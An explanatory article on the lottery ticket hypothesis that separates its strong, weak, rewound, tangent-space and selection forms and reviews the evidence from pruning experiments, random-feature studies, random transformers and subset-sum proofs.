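# Strong and weak forms of the lottery ticket hypothesis, and which hold for modern neural networks

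## Random initialisation, pruning and the claims called the lottery ticket hypothesis

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that, before training, a large neural network with random starting values contains a much smaller network that would do as well as the whole if trained on its own. They called the smaller network a winning ticket because its starting values are lucky. Any given small network is very unlikely to have such values, but a large network contains an enormous number of small ones.

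Other writers have since used the name for several further claims. A bolder one is that the small network needs no training at all. A more cautious one is that it does well only if the large network has first been trained briefly. Others concern how ordinary training works. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support another.

### Weights, initialisation and training

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula that turns input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into output numbers, such as a score for each kind of object the image might show. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights are the adjustable part of the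 formula. The whole network is usually written f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the list of all the weights. The networks in the original lottery ticket experiments had between about 266,000 and 20 million weights, and large language models have many billions.

Before training, software draws each weight in θ independently at random, typically from a bell curve centred on zero. One standard method uses a standard deviation of √(2/n), where n is the number of neurons in the layer below. The weights are random because two neurons that start with identical weights would get identical corrections during training and keep computing the same thing. The random starting list of weights is called the initialisation, written θ₀.

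Training then adjusts the weights, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a similar method. The program runs a small batch of examples through the network and measures the error, or loss. It then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Each round is called an iteration, and the original experiments ran for tens of thousands of them. Researchers keep two sets of examples out of training. They use the loss on the validation set to tell when further training has stopped helping, and the accuracy on the test set to measure the network's final performance.

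Most of the weights in a trained network are dispensable. Engineers have known this for decades and exploit it by pruning, which means permanently setting chosen weights to zero. Pruning can often remove more than 90% of the weights with no loss of accuracy. Frankle and Carbin started by asking why, if the small network is good enough at the end, we don't train it from the beginning. Until then, pruned networks that were retrained from new random weights had generally ended up less accurate than the originals.

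### Masks

A pruning mask m is a list with a zero for each weight removed and a one for each weight kept. Multiplying the mask and the weights θ entry by entry, written m⊙θ, sets the removed weights to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The dense network, with every weight in place, is f(x; θ), and the subnetwork is f(x; m⊙θ).

Here is a network small enough to check by hand. It has three inputs, one hidden neuron and one output, and so four weights:

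f(x; θ) = w₄ · ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃)

Suppose the random draw gives θ₀ = (0.5, −1.2, 0.8, 2.0), and the task is to return the first input when it is positive and zero otherwise, ignoring the other two inputs. For x = (3, 2, 0), the untrained network's hidden neuron has a total of 1.5 − 2.4 = −0.9, which ReLU turns into 0, so the network outputs 0 instead of 3. The mask m = (1, 0, 0, 1) sets the middle two weights to zero and leaves the others at their initial values, giving (0.5, 0, 0, 2.0). The network then computes 2.0 · ReLU(0.5x₁), which is correct for every input.

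Two features of this toy case carry over to real networks. First, the mask changed what a neuron computed instead of uncovering one that already did the job. The only hidden neuron computed a mixture of all three inputs, and it followed x₁ alone only once the mask cut off the other two. Second, there are many possible masks. Four weights allow 2⁴ = 16, while 266,000 weights allow 2^266,000, a number with about 80,000 digits.

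### Iterative magnitude pruning

With that many masks nobody can try them all, so the lottery ticket experiments needed a way of picking a promising one. Frankle and Carbin used a procedure now known as iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Draw random weights θ₀ and start with a mask of all ones.
2. Train the network to completion.
3. Find the surviving weights that ended up closest to zero, say the lowest 20%, and set their mask entries to zero.
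4. Reset every other weight to the value it had in θ₀.
5. Go back to step 2 with the smaller network, and stop when it is small enough.

In the toy network, suppose training ends at (0.7, −0.1, 0.05, 1.4). The middle two weights are the smallest in magnitude, so pruning half the weights gives the mask (1, 0, 0, 1). Resetting the remaining weights to their initial values gives (0.5, 0, 0, 2.0), as before.

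Step 4 differs from ordinary pruning, which keeps the trained values and tunes them a little further. Here the procedure uses the trained values only to choose the mask, then discards them. The method takes a lot of compute because every round is a full training run. Removing 20% of the remaining weights per round leaves about 21% of the original weights after seven rounds and about 3.5% after fifteen. A one-shot version trains once and prunes directly to the target size, which takes less compute but finds larger tickets.

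Pruning methods also differ in how they distribute the cuts across layers. In their smaller networks, Frankle and Carbin pruned each layer at a set rate. In the deeper ones, they ranked the weights of all the convolutional layers together, because the layers differed so much in size that an equal rate would have left the small ones with too few weights. One network had 1,728 weights in its first layer and 2.35 million in its last.

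A control experiment keeps the mask but replaces θ₀ with new random weights before training again. This tests whether the particular initial values matter or only the pattern of connections. In the original experiments on small image networks, the networks with new weights did worse, so the initial values mattered too.

### The original hypothesis and the conjecture beside it

In its original wording the hypothesis is about a dense, randomly initialised network. Such a network contains a subnetwork with initial weights that let it, "when trained in isolation", reach the full network's test accuracy in "at most the same number of iterations". Frankle and Carbin also give a formal version. Train the dense network from θ₀, and let j be the iteration at which its validation loss is lowest and a its test accuracy at that point. Train the subnetwork from m⊙θ₀, holding the mask fixed, and let j′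 and a′ be the same two quantities. Under the hypothesis some mask m exists for which

- j′ ≤ j (it learns at least as fast),
- a′ ≥ a (it ends at least as accurate), and
- ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ| (the number of ones in the mask is far smaller than the number of weights).

The last condition matters most, because a mask of all ones meets the other two trivially, and a mildly pruned network often meets them whichever weights are removed. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) call a subnetwork "matching" if it reaches the full network's accuracy, and call a level of pruning trivial if randomly chosen subnetworks match too. The hypothesis is interesting only at higher, nontrivial levels of pruning.

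"In isolation" means that the deleted weights stay at zero throughout, so the rest of the network cannot contribute to the ticket's training. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that the original demonstration trained the dense network first and derived the mask from the result. The hypothesis is only that a suitable mask exists, not that anyone could have identified it in advance. One successful search therefore proves that a given network has a ticket, while a failed search may just mean that the search was poor.

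Alongside the hypothesis, Frankle and Carbin offered a conjecture that they said they had not tested: "SGD seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights." They suggested that this could explain why large networks are easier to train than small ones. A larger network has more subnetworks, so there are more chances that one of them is well initialised. The conjecture concerns what happens inside the dense network during ordinary training, without pruning. It is the more exciting of the two ideas for anyone who wants to understand training. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a review on the discussion forum LessWrong, notes that people often call the conjecture "the lottery ticket hypothesis" as well, and uses the name that way itself.

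### Four more claims

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) made the boldest claim about subnetworks in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, conjecturing that a sufficiently large random network contains a subnetwork that is accurate without any training of its weights. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) proved a version of this in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*: for any target network with bounded weights, a wide enough random network will, with high probability, contain a subnetwork whose outputs stay within a chosen small distance of the target's. Although no weights are trained, choosing the mask that selects the subnetwork still takes data in practice.

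The cautious claim arose because resetting to θ₀ stopped producing winning tickets in larger networks under standard training settings. In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues changed step 4 to return the surviving weights to their values at some early iteration k instead of iteration 0, which they call rewinding. The revised hypothesis is that, for some k much smaller than the full training time T*, there is a sparse mask with which the subnetwork, started from the weights at step k, matches the dense network within the remaining T* − k iterations. Frankle and colleagues decline to call such subnetworks winning tickets because the weights at step k are no longer random. *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (2021) goes further and treats rewinding as a fundamentally different line of research, since the question becomes how much dense training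 a subnetwork needs rather than what was there at the start.

A third addition leaves subnetworks behind. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, in the LessWrong post *updating the lottery ticket hypothesis*, starts from the idea that the weights of very large networks move only slightly in training. If so, a linear approximation around θ₀ describes everything training can reach:

F(x) = f(x; θ₀) + Δθ · ∂f/∂θ(x; θ₀)

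The derivative measures how much a small change in each weight would change the output for input x, and Δθ is the list of changes that training makes. Each choice of Δθ gives one function F, and these functions make up the tangent space of the network at θ₀. In this version, these functions are the tickets. The random draw of θ₀ fixes them, and training selects one that fits the data.

The remaining and simplest claim is that an untrained network, with nothing deleted, already has neurons or circuits that do the task. A circuit is a group of neurons and their connections that together compute something identifiable. For instance, a random image network would already contain a neuron that activates for dogs. Together with the original hypothesis and the conjecture, this makes six claims.

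| Claim | Assertion | Deletion of weights | Training of weights | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made circuit claim | The untrained, unpruned network already has neurons or circuits that perform the task | None | None | Searches of untrained networks that turn up no neuron or circuit whose activity follows the task |
| Strong lottery ticket hypothesis | A large enough random network has a subnetwork that performs the task with no weight training | Yes | None; only the mask is chosen | A task that no mask can handle however large the random network; for practical purposes, a required size far beyond real networks |
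| Original (weak) hypothesis | A random network has a sparse subnetwork that, trained alone from θ₀, matches the dense network | Yes, at initialisation | Yes, the survivors only | Thorough searches that find no matching subnetwork beyond trivial pruning levels |
| Rewound subnetwork | A sparse subnetwork matches the dense network if it starts from the weights at an early step k | Yes, at step k | Yes, all weights up to step k and then the survivors | Matching subnetworks that appear only late in training, or never |
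| Tangent-space version | Training picks one of the functions that a linear approximation around θ₀ can reach | None | Yes, all weights, by small amounts | Trained networks that clearly outperform their own linear approximation, or whose neurons come to compute new things |
| Selection conjecture | Ordinary training finds and amplifies parts of the dense network that were favourably initialised | None | Yes, all weights | Final circuits that nothing in the initial weights predicts, or that form just as well after a redraw of the supposedly favoured weights |

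### Which claims imply which

The original hypothesis implies the rewound version, because the rewound version allows k = 0. The converse does not hold, since a subnetwork might need the first few hundred steps of dense training.

The ready-made circuit claim nearly implies the strong hypothesis. If the untrained network contains a working circuit, a mask can keep it and delete whatever would interfere with it, provided some path carries its signal to the output. The strong hypothesis does not imply the ready-made circuit claim. The four-weight network is a counterexample, since it has a perfect untrained subnetwork but no neuron that does the task.

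The strong hypothesis nearly implies the original one. A subnetwork that is accurate at iteration 0 meets the original's requirement on training speed, but it may not meet the requirement on accuracy. Ramanujan and colleagues compare the subnetwork with a trained network that has the same number of weights, whereas the original hypothesis compares it with the trained dense network, which may well be more accurate. The original hypothesis does not imply the strong one, because a winning ticket may be useless until it is trained. Frankle and Carbin found that the weights in their tickets tended to move further during training than the other weights, so the tickets were not simply subnetworks that already worked at initialisation.

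The selection conjecture is separate from all the subnetwork claims. A commenter on Wentworth's post points out that the original experiments show that a subnetwork could have trained well alone, but do not establish that its weights change in the same way when the whole network is trained. The conjecture also does not imply the original hypothesis, because training might amplify a well-placed group of weights that would fail to train without its neighbours. Even the existence of a circuit that already works at initialisation would not establish the conjecture, since SGD could build a different one.

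As for the tangent-space version, Wentworth sees it as one member of a wider family. In a comment under *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* he describes the common theme as a set of models fixed at initialisation, from which training mostly selects a winner instead of constructing one piece by piece. That puts it near the selection conjecture in spirit, but the two can come apart. Training could stay within the linear approximation while spreading its changes thinly over every weight, with no favoured part anywhere. It is independent of the strong hypothesis too. In the toy network the hidden neuron is off for the input (3, 2, 0), and slightly different weights would leave it off, so all the derivatives are zero and every function in the tangent space returns 0 where the task calls for 3. The right mask is available and the right tangent function is not. (One neuron is a very unfair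 test of an idea about enormous networks. It does show that the two claims are logically separate.)

### Two meanings of "strong"

In research papers, "strong" has a settled meaning. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, define the strong hypothesis as the claim that pruning alone can turn a large enough random network into an approximation of any target network. *Double-Scoring* (2026) calls subnetworks that work untrained strong tickets and those that need training weak tickets. *Investigating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Variational Quantum Circuits* (2025) makes the same distinction in quantum computing. The weak hypothesis is called weak because it claims less about the random weights, not because there is less evidence for it.

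Forum discussions use "strong" differently. Wentworth writes that the "strongest forms" of the hypothesis seem implausible, and his example is a dog-recognising circuit present at initialisation. He means a circuit that works without pruning, which is the ready-made circuit claim. A proof of the strong hypothesis therefore doesn't conflict with a dismissal of its "strongest forms". From here on, "strong" has the research meaning.

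The same blurring appears in the summary that introduced many forum readers to the idea, written by Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster. Wentworth took this summary as his starting point. In Kokotajlo's version, a random network has a subnetwork that is "already decent at the task", and training reinforces that subnetwork while the others are "dampened so as to not interfere".

The first half of the summary could mean that the subnetwork is decent with the rest of the network still attached, which is the ready-made circuit claim, or that it is decent only once the rest is removed, which is a milder version of the strong hypothesis. It is milder because "decent" can mean very little. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* allows that it might mean better than chance and worse than linear regression. The second half is the selection conjecture, with an added detail about the losing subnetworks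 that Frankle and Carbin did not include. The summary omits the original hypothesis, because it does not mention deleting weights, training the remainder alone and comparing the result with the full network.

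## Whether an untrained network already contains task-specific neurons

The ready-made circuit claim is the strongest of the six and in principle the easiest to check. In 2021, Wentworth dismissed his own example of it, a dog-recognising circuit, on the grounds that modern networks are "big, but not that big".

Some readers thought this conflicted with experiments in which untrained subnetworks classify images, so he restated it more carefully in the comments. He finds it implausible that a random, unpruned network contains a single neuron that reliably detects dogs. The experiments relied on masks, and he considers choosing a mask a kind of optimisation. He conceded that very small circuits, such as edge detectors (which respond to a boundary between light and dark), could well exist from the start.

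If a robust dog neuron existed at initialisation, SGD would only have to train the rest of the network to use its output, and Wentworth agrees that "picking a winning ticket" would then describe training very well. If no neuron's activity initially correlates with dogs, nothing would lead SGD to strengthen one neuron over another for detecting them.

### More functions than neurons

Wentworth argues by counting the possible detectors. A detector with n yes-or-no inputs has 2ⁿ possible input patterns and can answer yes or no to each, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) different detectors. That is about 4 billion for five inputs and about 10^308 for ten.

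Nearly all of the roughly 10^308 functions of ten binary inputs are patternless lookup tables that nobody would want, so a fairer count includes only the functions that small circuits can compute. If each gate combines two earlier signals in one of 16 ways, there are at most (16(n + s)²)^s circuits with n inputs and s gates. For ten inputs and 20 gates, this bound is about 10^83, which is a tiny fraction of 10^308 but still far larger than the number of neurons in a large language model, which is only in the millions.

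The formula counts many circuits more than once, but a cruder example avoids this problem. With 100 inputs, checking whether every input in a chosen group is on takes at most 99 gates. There are 2^100 (about 10^30) such groups, and each gives a different function. If each neuron in a network computed one of these functions, chosen at random, ten million neurons would include a given function with a probability of about 10⁻²³.

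Wentworth grants that dog detectors are much more special than a typical small circuit, but he thinks that equally special functions are still exponentially numerous. He asserts this without deriving it. A commenter objected that a slightly larger network has about as many subnetworks as there are small circuits, so the two counts might cancel. That is correct if pruning is allowed, and it is the idea behind the theorems on the strong hypothesis, but it doesn't produce a working neuron in the unpruned network.

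A bigger weakness is that the count excludes neurons that are only approximately right. A neuron that agreed with a perfect dog detector on 90% of images would be extremely useful to SGD, and many more possible neurons would agree that closely than would match the detector exactly.

### How close the luckiest neuron comes

A rough calculation can allow for neurons that match a feature only approximately. This one is an illustration and does not come from Wentworth or any published paper. A neuron's weights define a direction in the space of its inputs. Suppose the feature we want is also a direction in that space. The cosine of the angle between the two directions measures how well they match, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the squared cosine is the share of the variance in the neuron's weighted sum that the feature accounts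 for.

The cosine between a random direction in d dimensions and a fixed target direction is roughly normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The best match among many random neurons is a few standard deviations above zero. The table compares a small first layer, whose filters each cover a 3×3 patch in three colours, with a very large number of neurons that have 4,096 inputs each.

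| | First-layer filters | Neurons in a wide layer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs per neuron (d) | 27 | 4,096 |
| Random neurons to choose from | 64 | 1,000,000 |
| Standard deviation of the cosine | 0.192 | 0.0156 |
| Expected best draw, in standard deviations | 2.35 | 4.86 |
| Best cosine | about 0.45 | about 0.08 |
| Share of variation explained | about 20% | about 0.6% |

So one of the 64 filters will probably be a passable detector for any given edge, but the best of a million wide neurons is nearly useless for its target. Even a trillion wide neurons would raise the best cosine to only about 0.11, and matching the small filters' 0.45 would take more than 10^200 neurons.

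The calculation does not account for the strong correlations between real inputs, which reduce the effective number of dimensions and make a match more likely. It also assumes that the layer below already represents "dog" along a single direction, which nothing in a random network ensures, and this makes a match less likely. Even so, simple features of a few inputs are probably likely to exist at initialisation, and the chance of a good match probably falls very fast as the number of relevant inputs grows.

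### Searches of untrained networks

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) ran an experiment much like a search for Wentworth's dog neuron, but with cats instead of dogs. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, they trained a network with a billion connections on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. They then tested every neuron as a detector of faces, human bodies and cats, trying 20 thresholds for each and reporting the best result. They also ran the same tests on the network at its random initialisation.

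| Target | Always answering "no" | Best neuron, untrained | Best neuron, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.8% | 67.0% | 81.7% |
| Human bodies | 64.8% | 66.5% | 76.8% |
| Cats | 64.8% | 66.0% | 74.6% |

The best untrained cat neuron beats a constant "no" by 1.2 percentage points. Even that margin is inflated, because picking the best of so many neurons and thresholds on the test images themselves rewards luck. Comparing each image with patches cut from the training images did better, at 67.8% for the best of 100,000 patches. When Le and colleagues retrained the network without the frames in which a standard face detector found a face, the accuracy of the best face neuron fell from 81.7% to 72.5%, so much of its ability to detect faces came from seeing them in training.

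The best evidence on the other side comes from neuroscience research into whether face-selective brain cells need visual experience. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave random weights to AlexNet, an image network with five convolutional layers, and showed it greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object. In the last convolutional layer, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures. Only about 43 units would pass the significance threshold (P < 0.001) by chance, even counting those that responded less to faces, so the effect is real. The face-selective units also responded more strongly to whole faces than to scrambled ones, and they remained selective when tested on sets of faces not used to select them. Other units responded more strongly to particular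 kinds of object.

That is more than the counting argument implies, and it fits poorly with the idea that random neurons are unrelated to high-level categories. But statistical selectivity is much easier to achieve than reliable detection. With 200 faces and 200 other images, a unit can count as selective at P < 0.001 if a random face produces a stronger response than a random non-face about 60% of the time. The images were also matched for brightness, contrast, size and position, which removes much of what makes detection hard in ordinary photographs.

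How much this counts against Wentworth depends on how reliable a neuron has to be before SGD can use it. One commenter suggested that very little reliability is needed and that Wentworth was overstating how wrong the simple lottery picture is. Wentworth accepted this as plausible. A weak preference for faces might be enough to give a neuron an early advantage in training. That would support the selection conjecture, but not the claim that the detector already exists before training.

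### Combinations of random neurons

A more basic objection to looking at neurons one at a time is that a weighted sum of neurons in some layer might detect dogs even if no single neuron does. Gradient descent can easily find such a sum, so it arguably counts as a ready-made feature. Wentworth agreed that the right standard might be broader than one neuron. His own replacement hypothesis, in which training stays close to initialisation, even allows combinations over all the network's weights.

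Researchers call this setup random features. With one hidden layer, the network computes

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ σ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where σ is a fixed function such as ReLU. The weights wᵢ and bᵢ keep their random values, and training adjusts only the uᵢ, the readout.

A trained readout can succeed even when no random neuron is close to the target. In the same 4,096-dimensional space, again ignoring the ReLU, no single random direction comes near the target, but a weighted sum of k random directions can achieve a squared cosine of about k/4,096. The cosine is 0.5 with 1,024 directions and 1 with 4,096, whatever the target. In the latter case, everything specific to the target is in the 4,096 trained coefficients, and the random directions serve only as a basis. A successful readout is therefore evidence about the random part of the network only if it does better than the same readout applied to the raw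 input.

In a classic result on images, Kevin Jarrett and colleagues reported in 2009 that a single layer of random convolutional filters, followed by pooling (which merges neighbouring responses) and a linear classifier, recognised 53% of the objects in the Caltech-101 dataset. Training the filters raised this only to 54.2%. Saxe, Koh and colleagues tried to explain why in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011).

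They studied units that slide one filter over a region of the image, square the responses and add them up. They proved that the input that excites such a unit most is, almost exactly, a regular pattern of stripes at whichever frequency is strongest in the filter. Because the architecture produces this result for any filter, a unit with random weights also detects stripes of some width and orientation, wherever they appear in the region, without needing a lucky draw of weights.

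On greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 images, which show ten kinds of animal and vehicle, a linear classifier got 28.2% from the raw pixels. The best of 11 random-weight architectures reached 53.2%, and the best trained one reached 59.5%. The random layer accounted for 25 of the 31 points that the trained one gained over raw pixels. However, these networks were shallow, and Saxe and colleagues stopped the final stage of training after 80 steps to save time. Random filters nearly matched trained ones at a time when the trained ones were little more than edge and stripe detectors. Deep trained networks now classify well over 95% of the colour CIFAR-10 images correctly.

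Theoretical results support a similar conclusion about what the readout can and cannot do. Sun and Gilbert (2018), in *On the Approximation Capabilities of ReLU Neural Networks and Random ReLU Features*, proved that learning with random ReLU features is universally consistent, meaning it approaches the best possible predictor as data and features increase. They also proved that feeding one such function into another produces functions that are much harder for random features to approximate, while networks with several trained layers can approximate them efficiently. Recognising a dog from its parts, and the parts from their edges, seems to have this layered structure.

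The number of features is the catch, as Yehudai and Shamir (2019) showed in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*. Their target is a single ReLU neuron with d inputs drawn from a bell curve. They proved that there are target neurons for which any random-feature model with a mean squared error of at most 1/50 must satisfy

r · maxᵢ |uᵢ| ≥ exp(Ω(d))

where r is the number of features. Either the number of features or the size of the readout weights has to grow exponentially with d. For features that first multiply the input by a random matrix, as ordinary random networks do, this applies to every target direction. Yet gradient descent learns a single neuron easily when it may move the neuron's own weights.

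The target neurons in the proof have very large weights (of norm d²), so their output rises extremely steeply. Neurons with smaller weights may be easier to imitate. Yehudai and Shamir also prove that one-hidden-layer networks can learn low-degree polynomials this way, but the required size grows exponentially with the degree. This agrees with the result for filters. In both cases, a modest number of random features is enough for simple functions of the input, but complicated functions need impossibly many.

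### Random transformers with trained embeddings

Language models are transformers, which work on tokens (words or pieces of words). The model uses a lookup table called the embedding to turn each token into a list of numbers, then adds another list for the token's position. The middle layers transform these lists and use attention to pass information between positions. Finally, a linear readout called the unembedding turns the result into a score for each possible next token.

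In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the middle layers at their random initial values and trained only the embedding and unembedding. The frozen part held about 25 million weights and the trained part between 90,000 and 630,000, depending on the task. The four tasks were adding two numbers modulo 199, recalling the value that had followed a given marker earlier in a sequence, adding ten-digit numbers, and judging whether brackets balance. The figures are median test accuracies over ten random draws for two-layer networks of width 1,024.

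| Task | Only unembedding trained | Only embedding trained | Both trained | Whole network trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.4% | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall by marker | 17.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten-digit addition | 27.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced brackets | 92.3% | 100% | 100% | 92.3% |

The column where both are trained has the most impressive results in favour of ready-made circuits, and Zhong and Andreas conclude from it that some algorithmic abilities are present before training. But the first column is the real test of the weighted-sum objection, because there the network receives its inputs in an arbitrary random code and training can only combine its outputs. Accuracy on modular addition is then 0.4%, no better than guessing among 199 answers. On recall and ten-digit addition, the scores are about the same as those of a transformer whose attention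 had been replaced with a plain running sum. This suggests the readout extracted little beyond which tokens had appeared.

The trained embedding therefore supplies much of the solution. For modular addition, it arranges the numbers in circles, as fully trained networks do, which gives the random layers inputs in a geometry they can use. The random layers combine information from different positions nonlinearly. This is necessary because the embedding is a lookup table and cannot add two numbers by itself, but the ability is generic until the embedding directs it to the task.

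The networks that succeed don't contain task-specific neurons either. After the first layer of the modular addition network, the ten most important directions accounted for 63.6% of the variation in activity, while the ten most active neurons accounted for 3.3%. The computation happens in a small subspace spread across nearly all the neurons. Zhong and Andreas call this subspace selection and distinguish it from the sparse subnetworks of the lottery ticket literature.

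Performance depends heavily on width. At a width of 16, the random transformer with trained embeddings scored 1.3% on modular addition, while a fully trained one of the same width scored 97.2%. Another experiment tested how well a random network 512 wide could imitate a smaller random transformer. It did this well only when the target was very narrow, and the error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 32.

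Ordinary text is harder still. On a collection of simple children's stories, a random transformer 512 wide with about 10 million trained weights reached a loss of 2.64, roughly that of a fully trained network 32 wide with 0.7 million weights. Wider fully trained networks reached 1.35. The random network wrote mostly grammatical sentences that made little sense. Four random layers did slightly worse than two, apparently because the earlier layers gave the later ones nothing to build on, whereas in trained networks they do.

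### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

If features in a language model are directions instead of neurons, researchers can search for them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small, separate network that learns a long list of directions and is trained to rebuild each activity pattern in the model from only a few of them. Researchers then have a language model describe what activates each direction, and score the description by how well it predicts where the direction is active.

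Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this method to the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with the same models at initialisation and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size. The scores were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. Taken at face value, this would mean that random transformers contain many interpretable features.

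Features in the random models tended to respond to a single token, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small", while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens. One in layer 8 picked out phrases about economic development. A few features of the trained 6.9-billion-weight model were both active on many tokens and well described by a single explanation. In the random models, the more tokens a feature responded to, the worse its explanation fitted.

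A control experiment by Heap and colleagues shows that the single-token features come from the input. When they gave each token a new random code every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance. An ordinary random embedding gives "papers" the same code each time, and multiplying that code by random matrices changes it without erasing it. So the untrained network contains a detector for the word "papers", in the form of a direction, because the word was already in the input. The random layers preserved that direction, and the trained autoencoder located it. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess models in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A chess concept like a knight fork is a relation between pieces, so no single input token represents it.

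The interpretability scores are a poor guide in any case. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on trained language models but froze the autoencoders' directions at random values, so that they could learn only when to use each direction. These random baselines had interpretability scores close to those of normal autoencoders, 0.87 against 0.90. One of the models had activity patterns of 2,304 numbers, and its autoencoder had 73,728 directions. By the earlier calculation, the best of that many uniformly random directions has a cosine of only about 0.09 with any given feature. A score that barely changes when the directions are random cannot show that an untrained network contains concepts. The evidence for the simple word detectors in the Pythia experiments is stronger, because one can see directly which token activates each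 detector. These detectors are the textual counterpart of the edge detectors that Wentworth conceded.

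## Why a large enough random network can be pruned into any smaller one

A random network with N weights has 2^N possible masks, or choices of which weights to delete. That is enough to make it imitate any sufficiently smaller network just by deleting weights. The argument against ready-made detectors doesn't rule this out, because it is based on the number of neurons, which is far smaller than both the number of things to detect and the number of masks.

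### The theorem

Pensia and colleagues proved the version on which most later work builds. The target is a fully connected ReLU network f with l layers, each d neurons wide. Its inputs have length at most 1, and none of its weight matrices can lengthen a vector (in technical terms, each has a spectral norm of at most 1). The random network g has 2l layers, and each weight is an independent uniform draw from [−1, 1]. Its layers alternate between width d and width

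C · d · log(d²l / min{ε, δ})

where ε is the permitted error, δ is the permitted probability of failure and C is a constant whose value the proof leaves open. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw, every such target f has a mask m for which

‖f(x) − g(x; m⊙θ₀)‖ < ε for all inputs x of length at most 1.

The random network is twice as deep as the target and wider by a factor that grows only logarithmically. The inputs must be bounded, because scaling up the input of a ReLU network without biases scales up its output and any error with it.

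The random weights are drawn before the target network is chosen, and a single draw works for every target of a given size and shape that meets the norm condition. The initial weights therefore aren't especially suited to any one task. For example, a random network that contains a good dog recogniser also contains a network of the same size and shape that labels dogs as cats.

### Replacing one weight with a choice of paths

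Consider one connection in the target, which multiplies its input x by a weight w. The random network probably has no weight equal to w. The proof therefore replaces the connection with a group of two-step paths, each running through its own hidden neuron. Path i has a random incoming weight aᵢ and a random outgoing weight bᵢ, so it carries bᵢ · ReLU(aᵢx). When aᵢ and x are both positive, ReLU changes nothing and the path contributes bᵢaᵢx. If the mask keeps a set S of these paths and deletes the rest, the group multiplies x by

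Σ bᵢaᵢ, summed over the paths i in S.

The problem is now to choose S so that this sum is close to w. Here is an example with five paths and a target weight of 0.37:

| Path | Incoming weight a | Outgoing weight b | Product | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | no |
| 2 | 0.80 | −0.65 | −0.52 | yes |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 | yes |
| 4 | 0.50 | −0.26 | −0.13 | no |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | yes |

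The three products that remain add up to 0.26 + 0.64 − 0.52 = 0.38. For an input of 0.5, the target connection gives 0.185 and the pruned group gives 0.19. Keeping only the best single path, the third, would have given an error in the weight of 0.11 instead of 0.01.

These five paths output zero for negative inputs, because their incoming weights are all positive and ReLU turns negative totals into zero. A path with a negative incoming weight outputs zero for positive x and contributes bᵢaᵢx for negative x. The proof therefore uses a second subset, taken from the paths with negative incoming weights, whose products also add up to roughly w. About half of random incoming weights are positive and half are negative, so covering both cases takes about twice as many neurons.

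### Why so few random numbers are enough

In the first proof, Malach and colleagues kept just one path for each sign. A uniform draw from [−1, 1] lands within ε of a given target with probability about ε, so the number of draws needed grows at least in proportion to 1/ε. Matching a weight to within 0.01, for example, takes about 100 draws on average.

There are many more sums than individual products. The five products above have 2⁵ = 32 subsets, whose sums run from −0.65 to 1.71, and every number between −0.5 and 0.5 is within 0.065 of one of them. Twenty products have about a million subsets. If the sums are spread fairly evenly over a range a few units wide, the typical gap between neighbouring sums shrinks in proportion to 2^(−n), where n is the number of products. Reducing the gap to ε then takes only about log₂(1/ε) products, plus a few more for safety.

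This reasoning treats the sums as independent, but they share most of their terms, so they might cluster and leave gaps. In 1998 George Lueker proved that if n is at least C · log(2 / min{ε, δ}) and the numbers are uniform on [−1, 1], then with probability at least 1 − δ every target between −½ and ½ is within ε of some subset sum. The products bᵢaᵢ are more concentrated near zero than uniform numbers, but their density between −½ and ½ never falls below a fixed level, so Pensia and colleagues could apply Lueker's result to them with a different constant.

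Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets*, prove a version for whole numbers that makes the logarithm easy to understand. They add the random numbers one at a time and track which targets some subset reaches. When they add a number X, a target z becomes reachable if z − X was reachable before, so the reachable set gains a copy of itself shifted by X. While the set is small, a random shift mostly lands on new targets, and the set grows exponentially, by nearly a quarter on average with each number. At 25% per step, coverage increases a hundredfold in about 21 steps, although the growth slows as the set fills up.

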